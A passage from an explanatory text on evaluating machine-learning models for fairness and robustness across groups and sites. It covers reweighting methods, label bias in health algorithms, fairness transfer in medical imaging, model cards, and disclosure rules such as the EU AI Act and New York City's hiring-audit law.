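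Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that no model can be calibrated for each group and also give sick people the same average score in both groups and healthy people the same average score in both, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. This conflict was part of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while the software's maker replied that a given score meant a similar risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

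Training a model for accuracy also tends to favour calibration over equal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Liu and colleagues that when base rates differ, a model that fits the data well for each group will be calibrated but have unequal error rates across groups. Many well-fitted models will therefore pass a test for calibration but fail one for equal error rates. An auditor has to choose between the tests based on how people will use the score. A doctor who tells a patient their risk is 20% needs that number to be right, but sensitivity matters more when patients can get treatment only after a positive result.

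### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

Real cases don't arrive labelled as easy or hard. Pfohl and colleagues give a general method that can control for any recorded variable:

1. Choose what to control for, such as the features, the true label or the model's own score.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from that variable alone, how likely each test example is to belong to the group in question.
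3. Weight every example in the whole test set by this probability, so that examples typical of the group count for more.
4. Calculate the weighted score and compare it with the group's own:

statistic = group's own score − population's score reweighted to the group

A statistic of zero means that the control variable accounts for the whole difference between the group and the population.

With 100 cases from each group, B supplies 40 of the 120 easy cases and 60 of the 80 hard ones, so each easy case gets a weight of 1/3 and each hard case a weight of 3/4. The weighted counts are 120 × 1/3 = 40 easy cases and 80 × 3/4 = 60 hard ones, which is B's mix.

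If the model errs on 30% of A's hard cases and 40% of B's, it errs on 37.5% of all hard cases. The reweighted population's error rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 37.5 = 24.5%, so B's statistic is 26 − 24.5 = 1.5 points. This is smaller than the 6 points from the direct comparison with A because the population includes B itself, which supplies three quarters of the hard cases. If B were only 5% of the population, its statistic would be 5.2 points. Teams should therefore be careful when comparing these statistics between groups of very different sizes.

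Using the whole population makes the result more stable because the weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. Reweighting one group directly to match another means dividing by a probability that may be close to zero, and when it is, a few unusual examples can dominate the result.

Which variable to control for depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, controlling for the features removes the gap, and under label shift, controlling for the true label does, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. Neither control is enough by itself under outcome shift or presentation shift. Controlling for the model's score removes the gap if each score corresponds to the same risk in every group, so it tests whether this holds.

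### Simulated people and Californians

Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the kind of shift. For each kind, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people from two groups and tested them on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. When the models did not use group membership, controlling for the features removed the gap in average loss under covariate shift but not under the other three kinds.

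They then used US census survey data from California, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Base rates ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. The other task was to predict whether each of about 730,000 people with low incomes had public health insurance. For this task, they ranged from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

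The features explained more of the performance differences for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity helped the income model only slightly but improved the insurance model's predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that race and ethnicity carried information about insurance that the other features lacked, which is evidence against covariate shift as the explanation. The test doesn't show what that information was, and nobody knows the true causes behind the data.

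The smallest group combined Native American and Pacific Islander people. On the income task, the same score did not mean the same risk for this group as for others. Adding race and ethnicity to the shared model did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because the group made up so little of the data.

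### How a control can hide a fault

A gap that disappears after reweighting may still come from a weakness in the model. In the first example, the model erred on 30% of hard cases in both groups. If a better model cut that to 10%, group A's error rate would fall from 10% to 6% and group B's from 20% to 8%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 2. A controlled evaluation of the original model shows no unexplained gap, even though a developer could remove most of the gap by improving performance on hard cases.

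Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, even an arbitrarily bad model passes the test that controls for the features, provided it does not use group membership. Controlling for the model's score has a similar weakness, because a badly fitted model with serious fairness problems can still give scores that mean the same thing in every group. A team should therefore also check whether a different model, or more training data from the group with more errors, reduces that group's error rate.

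The choice of control can also guarantee a reassuring answer. If a team defined "hard" cases as the ones the model got wrong, reweighting would explain every gap. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), says that choosing suitable controls requires knowledge of the subject and that unsuitable ones can give misleading results.

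A third difficulty arises when the groups hardly overlap. If the features almost reveal which group a person belongs to, the method gives people in the group weights near 1 and everyone else weights near 0. It then compares the group with itself, so the statistic is close to zero whatever the cause of the gap. This is a particular risk when the groups are domains. If one hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable pattern in every image, controlling for the images will appear to explain that hospital's results, even though no other hospital has comparable images. A team could control for patients' age and diagnosis instead, and should check that both hospitals have enough patients of each kind.

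### Missing people and wrong labels

All of these calculations assume that the test data represent the people the model will serve. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues broke this assumption by including 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other.

Among people in the data whose true risk is 50%, the share with the outcome is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.40) = 38% in the first group and 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.40) = 24% in the second. A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate the risk for both groups, and by more for the second. No calibration check on the same data will show the error. If the team knew the inclusion rates, it could correct for them by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. The team can't estimate those rates from the data alone, so it has to find them elsewhere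 or assume them.

Labels can also be wrong in a way that favours one group. The best-known case is software that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined it at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme meant for people with complex health needs, which provided dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

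The score was nearly equally well calibrated as a predictor of cost for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An evaluation that used cost as the label and controlled for the score would have found little difference between the two groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues then replaced cost with measures of health. At the score that qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate their needs. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work schedules, distrust and discrimination by doctors.

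A count of diagnosed conditions could have the same flaw, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings provide a partial check. They showed that Black patients with the same score had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The effect on who got help was large. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs,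 compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

The researchers needed a second label to reveal this problem, and they had to assume that this label was closer to the programme's purpose. No reweighting of the cost data could have revealed it.

### A hospital with sicker patients

A robustness evaluator often doesn't need to investigate a gap further if case mix explains it. The evaluator wants to know whether the model has stopped working in a new place, and in that case reweighting shows that it performs as expected for the patients there. Van Amsterdam considers a change in a prognostic model's discrimination in a new setting expected and "no cause for concern", whereas a marked change in calibration may deserve investigation.

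A fairness auditor may start from the same finding. Suppose groups A and B are the patients of two hospitals, and B's patients are sicker. Reweighting explains the whole gap, but B's patients still receive twice as many wrong predictions. The same statistics can arise in two different situations. B may be a specialist centre that accepts difficult referrals, in which case the difference in patients is part of how the health system is meant to work. Or B's patients may be sicker because their neighbourhoods have few doctors and they arrive late. Then the difference is itself an injustice, and the model's errors add to it.

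A study of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the two readings work on real data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

| Health system | Type | Visits with sepsis | Area under the ROC curve |
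|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Specialist referral centre | 5.9% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Specialist referral centre | 7.1% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | Academic and community hospitals | 3.7% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | Safety-net hospital | 2.2% | 0.92 |

The model did worse at the two specialist centres, which had more sepsis and longer stays. An earlier version had shown a similar pattern across nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, that version performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

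A robustness evaluator could reasonably take case mix as the leading explanation, but it is still a hypothesis, because Wong and colleagues did not reweight the patients and each health system had tuned the model to its own records. Hospital procedures also differed. The model cannot give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Faster blood tests might narrow that difference, but reweighting patients by illness would not explain it.

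Even with a complete explanation, Michigan wouldn't know whether to use the model. At that threshold, only 13% of the patients the model flagged there had sepsis. A hospital that has set a minimum standard should apply it to the model's score on its actual mix of patients, because those are the patients its staff will treat.

A fairness auditor first asks why patients differ. The model scored best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital, which treats many people who are poor or uninsured. But half of its visits lasted about five hours or less, so many of its patients may have been easy to recognise as not having sepsis. A high score across all visits is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works for the hospital's sickest patients.

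Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major deviations to suggest that group membership itself made the model better or worse. This interprets a fairness audit as a robustness evaluation would, taking the sepsis rates as given. At all four health systems, the recorded rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times as high for white patients as for Black patients. Differences in age or other illnesses may account for this, but the label could also contribute. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so anyone whose sepsis went untreated was counted as not having it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, that group's recorded rate will be lower, and a model that misses the same patients will be scored as correct on them.

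The definition of sepsis also matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that another hospital model's discrimination, precision and warning time varied substantially with the definition. An auditor could check whether the recorded rates leave out missed cases by asking physicians to review the records of a random sample of patients from each group who never received cultures and antibiotics.

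## Checking whether group results hold at a new site

A team that has measured and explained a gap between groups at one hospital still doesn't know how large the gap will be at another. Models with nearly equal scores across groups at one site have had very unequal scores at another, and the pooled score at the new site may not reveal this. Like robustness researchers, fairness auditors therefore need to repeat the test in every new domain, scoring each group separately.

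### Income predictions across US states

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census surveys to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained each model on a different state and tested it on all 50 states. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires the model to predict a high income for the same share of each racial group. They tested each model as trained, and again after adjusting each group's threshold so that the model met this requirement in the state it was trained on.

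Accuracy and parity varied substantially between states in both cases, and a model that met the requirement in its home state could violate it in another. Ding and colleagues call the results of moving a model to another state unpredictable because either measure could get better or worse. An evaluator therefore can't estimate performance in a new state by subtracting a standard amount from the home-state results.

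Time mattered less than place. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its parity gap hardly changed. Over two decades, the gaps grew more for models trained with fairness methods. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, trained income models on census data from before 1996 and tested them on data from 2015. They added the differences between men and women in false positive and false negative rates. Ordinary training gave a total of 15.5 points on the old data and 14.7 on the new. An existing fairness method cut the total to 5.9 on the old data but only to 12.4 on the new. The team's own method did better, at 4.8 and 8.2. An income of $50,000 was also much less common in 1994 than in 2015, so the task had changed too.

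### Medical models in new settings

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a telemedicine service in two US states. The model's accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new US cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

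The team then tested what had changed. The Colombian patients were older, the prevalence of some conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed too. When all of these change at once, none of the standard guarantees that fairness will carry over apply.

Schrouff and colleagues tested the second model only within one Boston hospital. It predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They developed it on general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units to being among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

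They then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment widened the gap to 11.4 points.

### Why a fix can fail elsewhere

Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of patients from groups A and B. At Hospital 1, most of group B's scans come from an old machine, so the model is less accurate for that group. The developer retrains the model with more weight on group B, which raises B's accuracy by 5 points and lowers A's by 5.

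| | Hospital 1, before | Hospital 1, after | Hospital 2, before | Hospital 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A accuracy | 90% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Group B accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pooled accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The developer favoured one group to compensate for a difference in machines at the original hospital. At Hospital 2, both groups use the same machines, so there was no gap to correct and the fix creates one. Pooled accuracy is 85% throughout.

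A gap can also open without any fix, because a new site may be harder for one group than for the other:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change in group 1's score − change in group 2's score)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied this sum to a model that decides whether a chest X-ray shows no disease. At the Californian hospital where they trained it, the model wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

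### Chest X-rays from six collections

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They compared groups on the errors that leave sick patients untreated. Fairness methods worked well on X-rays from Boston. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over, and some fairness methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

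Models that performed better overall in Boston also performed better overall on the new collections, as accuracy on the line would predict. However, OODSelect's X-ray results show that such pooled agreement can hide reversals. Gaps between groups were much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a model's gap across age groups in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

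Some gaps persist across sites. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one model on three collections. On all three, the model scored worse for women than for men, and worst for patients under 40. F1 scores for patients under 40 ranged from 0.34 to 0.62, though F1 also falls when a disease is rarer. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a general-purpose model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five international collections. A gap at several sites is therefore a good reason to expect one at the next, but equal scores at one site are weak evidence of equal scores elsewhere.

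### Which model to choose

Yang and colleagues also asked which model a developer should pick without data from the new site. They kept only models that performed nearly as well overall as the best ordinary one, then tested eight selection rules across 42 combinations of external collection, characteristic and condition. They compared each rule's choice with the model that had the smallest gap at the new site.

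On average, picking the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original site. To measure how much the features revealed, the team froze them and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. The published p-value for the comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, is smaller than a rank test on 42 settings could produce, so the test probably counted resampled averages as separate observations. The p-value doesn't mean the rule is nearly certain to work at a particular hospital.

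A newer study gives another reason for caution. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of one network contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps between groups (*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*).

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain how removing demographic information from a model's features can backfire. A developer can make the features look alike across whole groups, or only among people with the same true label. The whole-group version makes the model flag the same share of each group, even if one group has more disease. On Dutch census data, the whole-group version raised the gap in equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.31, while the same-label version lowered it to 0.03. On X-rays showing fluid in the lungs,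 both versions reduced the gap, from 0.10 to 0.05 and 0.02 respectively, but made calibration less equal between the sexes.

The method that performed best for Yang and colleagues targets the whole-group version. Parikh and colleagues suspect that such methods have helped because they removed only part of the demographic information. A sensible compromise is to choose the model with the least demographic encoding from those with similar results, and still test it at the new site.

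### What theory can promise

Under label shift, when only each group's base rate changes between the old site and the new one, the model's true and false positive rates for each group stay exactly the same, and so does any gap in equalized odds.

Demographic parity has no such protection, but Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, proved a limit on how much worse it can get. For two groups under the same kind of shift:

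new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + sum over groups of (largest change in base rate × difference between true and false positive rates)

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If one group's base rate can change by up to 5 points and the other's by up to 10, the parity gap can grow by at most 0.05 × 70 + 0.10 × 70 = 10.5 points. It grows that much only if the two base rates move in opposite directions. A more accurate model has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so the limit on how much its gap can grow is higher.

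Chen and colleagues give a similar bound for covariate shift, where only the mix of features changes. On census data, the bound for changes over time overestimated the growth in the parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. The bound for moves between states was useful only for some choices of threshold.

These guarantees depend on two assumptions that data from the home site can't confirm. Someone must know in advance how far each group's data can shift, and the shift must be of one simple kind, so the bounds don't cover a compound shift like the move to Colombia. *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) avoids specifying the kind of shift by training a model to be fair on the worst data within a chosen distance of the training data. The developer still has to choose that distance, and the guarantee fails if the new site's data lie outside it.

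### Training for hospitals nobody has seen

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, domain generalisation methods did not make models fairer without lowering performance, and they brought no consistent improvement at new sites. The team trained models on X-rays from two US hospitals and tested them on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Averaged over eight conditions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.862 for ordinary training and between 0.794 and 0.857 for the domain generalisation methods. A model trained at the Spanish hospital scored 0.894.

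The choice of validation data mattered more. In one test on intensive care records, the team added a false clue that matched the correct answer for 80–100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the test region. Ordinary models chosen for their performance in the training regions scored 0.305, worse than guessing. Those chosen for their performance in a separate region, where the clue was right half the time, scored 0.678. More varied training regions also helped. A developer with data from four hospitals may therefore do better to keep one for choosing the model than to train on all four.

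Adding data from more hospitals doesn't reliably help every group. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models for 12 US hospitals on 1,000 patients each, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. For one hospital, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was "Other". Adding more patients from a group didn't reliably improve that group's results either. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups are probably noise.

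More encouragingly, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports gains from adding synthetic images to the training data, including for X-ray models tested on another hospital's images. A hospital using such a method would still need to measure the results for its own patients.

### Which cells to fill first

Few teams can fill every cell of a table of groups by sites, so the order matters:

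1. Start with the site that will use the model next. Measure the groups that did worst at home and those whom errors would harm most, along with a comparison group at the same site.
2. Add the groups whose patients, equipment or base rates differ most between the two sites. A group that did well at home may lose the most.
3. Test the same groups at the site least like the one where the developer built the model. This is usually more informative than testing at another similar hospital.
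4. Refill the cells at every site after retraining the model or changing a threshold.

*Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* is a good example of the third step. Its team kept one urban hospital out of model development, partly because that hospital's patients were varied. They then used 630,000 visits to the hospital to repeat the breakdown of model performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The hospital belonged to the same health system as the others, so the study is less informative about hospitals outside that system.

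If a model performs worse for a group at the new site, the next step is to find out which of the group's patients are affected. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates a new hospital's patients into those who resemble the development data and those who don't. Poor results only among patients who don't resemble it suggest a gap in the training data. If results are poor among patients who do, that suggests something else differs, such as how the hospital records diagnoses.

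Evaluators should state which sites their fairness claims are based on. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports that, in data from one academic hospital in Boston, all 16 groups it tested met its fairness thresholds. The paper warns that this result may not generalise to community and rural hospitals.

Testing more sites supports a broader claim, but the evidence builds slowly. The formula that bounds the failure rate after a perfect score on a small group also works when each "example" is a whole site. If a model meets its minimum score for every group at all five sites in a test, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%. With 20 sites, the bound is 14%. These bounds assume that the tested sites are a random sample of the places that will use the model, which is rarely true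 of hospitals that volunteer for a study.

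## Publishing the results and making others publish them

A hospital buying an X-ray model can learn from the developer's tests only if the developer publishes the results for each group and site, which few developers do. Researchers have tried to change this with a standard document called a model card, and some governments require certain breakdowns by law. Both efforts have produced many documents, but these often lack the figures a buyer or job applicant would need.

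### The parts of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers release every model with a card of one or two pages. Raji and Gebru, who worked on the facial analysis audits, were co-authors. The paper cites car safety as a precedent. Testers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

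The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that could affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision threshold and method of estimating uncertainty |
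| Evaluation data | Test sets, reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test set |

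The "factors" section matters most for robustness because it covers instruments and environments as well as groups of people. Instruments include the camera's lens, settings and software. Environments include conditions such as dim light or humid air, in which face detectors are often less accurate. Both are effectively domains, so this part of fairness practice covered domains from the start.

Developers list the factors that could plausibly affect performance and those the model card reports, then explain any differences between the two lists. This helps buyers see which factors nobody has tested.

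Mitchell and colleagues ask for a score for each of these factors alone and for combinations of them, with confidence intervals where possible. A combination can pair a group with a condition, such as darker-skinned people in dim light. They also recommend listing every type of error, because readers care about different ones. In their example, the operator of a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false matches.

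They suggest using two test sets if the expected users are all alike. One matches those users, and the other contains people the model may handle less well, such as children or the elderly.

### Two example cards

The first example card describes a smile detector that the team trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter. It has results only for gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. A reader can see at once that nobody measured how the detector performs in dim light or with a different lens.

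The card gives four error rates for each gender, each of two age groups and each combination of gender and age, with 95% intervals. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, meaning a larger share of the detector's "smiling" predictions for them were wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed a larger share of their smiles.

The false discovery rate is one minus precision, so it depends on the base rate. The false discovery rate for older men may be higher partly because they smile less in these photographs. The card also includes false positive rates, which do not depend on the base rate.

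The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the card has no out-of-distribution result. The card's format has room for results by domain, but that doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model on other domains.

The second card describes the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. In real comments, some groups attract far more abuse than others, so a difference in scores could come from the comments instead of the classifier. The team therefore tested the classifier on artificial sentences, made by swapping identity terms into the same templates.

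Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. Version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card published at launch might have exposed the problem earlier. They also want a new card with each release, since a buyer who relied on the first card would misjudge the fifth version. The card warns that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments, so the improvement is weak evidence about longer or subtler ones.

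Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubt that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, and they also recommend outside audits.

### What developers publish

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, turned the proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to the documentation of 132 models. More than half of the documents lacked 18 of the 22 kinds of information. Only 32% mentioned uses to avoid, and under 10% supported a discussion of ethics with measurements, such as error rates by group. The questions covered only whether information was present, so a vague sentence counted as much as a full table.

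Fifty of these documents came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Although the site labels each model's description "Model Card", these descriptions contained, on average, about as much of the recommended information as documents elsewhere that never mentioned model cards.

One of the better examples concerned domains. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warned that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden and in dark lighting. A shop could check its own cameras against that list. By contrast, another company's card stated that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but gave no evidence of whether this worked.

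*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face on a larger scale. Of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, 32,111 had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, because popular models were more likely to have one. The table shows how many cards had each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
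|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

About 27% of the evaluation sections discussed results, so only about 4% of all the cards had an evaluation section with results. Those results were usually pooled. The researchers searched for sections by keyword and may have missed some with unusual headings, but that would not explain such a large shortage.

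Writing the model card is a small part of the work of reporting results by group. One researcher wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But a writer can't add results by group that quickly if the developer never labelled the groups.

Automating these reports might help more than urging people to write them. Only 2% of the model cards covered environmental impact, and model-building software had generated about 85% of those sections. The same software could report a model's score for each camera or hospital, with the number of examples beside each score, whenever the test data record where each example came from.

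Model cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found them for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. But only 231 of the 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description. They also built software that writes a card from a model's files and papers. Of 48 cards it produced, 26 were entirely correct, and most errors in the others were minor.

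Software of this kind can organise results but can't supply missing ones. A companion tool, which rearranges existing cards, writes "Not available" in any section for which the original card has no information. This is useful because readers are more likely to notice an empty row for "results by hospital" than a missing row.

### The leading laboratories

The largest AI companies publish longer documents, often called system cards, with their models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed those for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and found extensive reporting on dangerous capabilities, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, though the emphasis differed greatly between companies.

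Such documents do break down results, most naturally by language. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, lists scores on a translated knowledge test for more than a dozen languages. These scores treat each language as a domain, so they don't show whether the model works equally well for a Nigerian and an American who both write in English.

System cards also often include BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. BBQ varies the people its questions describe, so it can't show whether the model gives better help to some users than others.

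Mamirov and colleagues score documentation out of 100, but their scheme does not separate bias testing from reporting performance by group. It gives 3 points for "Fairness & Bias Evaluations", with BBQ as the named example, and has no item for performance by user group, region or setting. A company could therefore get full marks without publishing a single disaggregated accuracy score.

They also examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though often superficially. These percentages are much higher than those from 2022, but the sample was far smaller and the two teams classified sections differently, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

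### Rankings that readers can split

A developer can't foresee every breakdown a reader will want. An alternative is to publish results example by example and let readers choose.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried this with LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data covered 135,634 votes on 53 models between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, so the overall ranking gave a lot of weight to what software developers wanted.

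They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models within each. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

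Some of the variation must be due to chance, because rankings are noisier in smaller categories. But the team adjusted for small samples, and 138 wins in 168 contests is too lopsided to be explained by chance alone.

Their software lets users select categories, give each a weight and inspect the prompts behind a score. The weights serve the same purpose as deployment shares in a test of an X-ray model. For example, a company building a tutoring app can ignore programming and count science twice. The software displays each category's result beside the combined ranking, so users can see a failure in one subject even when the average is good.

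Anyone who chooses the weights can favour a particular model, so a published ranking should state its weights. Splitting the data also doesn't correct errors in the votes. On mathematical questions where only one of the two answers was right, voters preferred the right one just 74% of the time. Ten practitioners tried the software, which is enough to learn how people might use it but not whether it helps them choose better models.

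### Rules for medicines, devices and high-risk AI

Regulators required medical results to be broken down by group long before anyone proposed model cards. Mitchell and colleagues date the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for clinical trials to 1998. Some earlier trials had included only men, and women had received overdoses of the resulting drugs.

The FDA has been less prescriptive about medical devices that use AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups and includes an example model card. Such guidance sets out what the agency expects in an application, but it is not binding.

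The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools and many medical devices. Where appropriate, the instructions for such a system must describe its performance for the specific groups of people on whom customers will use it. The developer must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use in its datasets, as far as the system's purpose requires.

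The second duty is weaker than the first because it concerns only the data, not performance. A developer could test a system on patients from five countries and satisfy the second duty without telling a buyer how well it performed in each country.

Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

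### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the most specific rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

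The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by every combination of the two.

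The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
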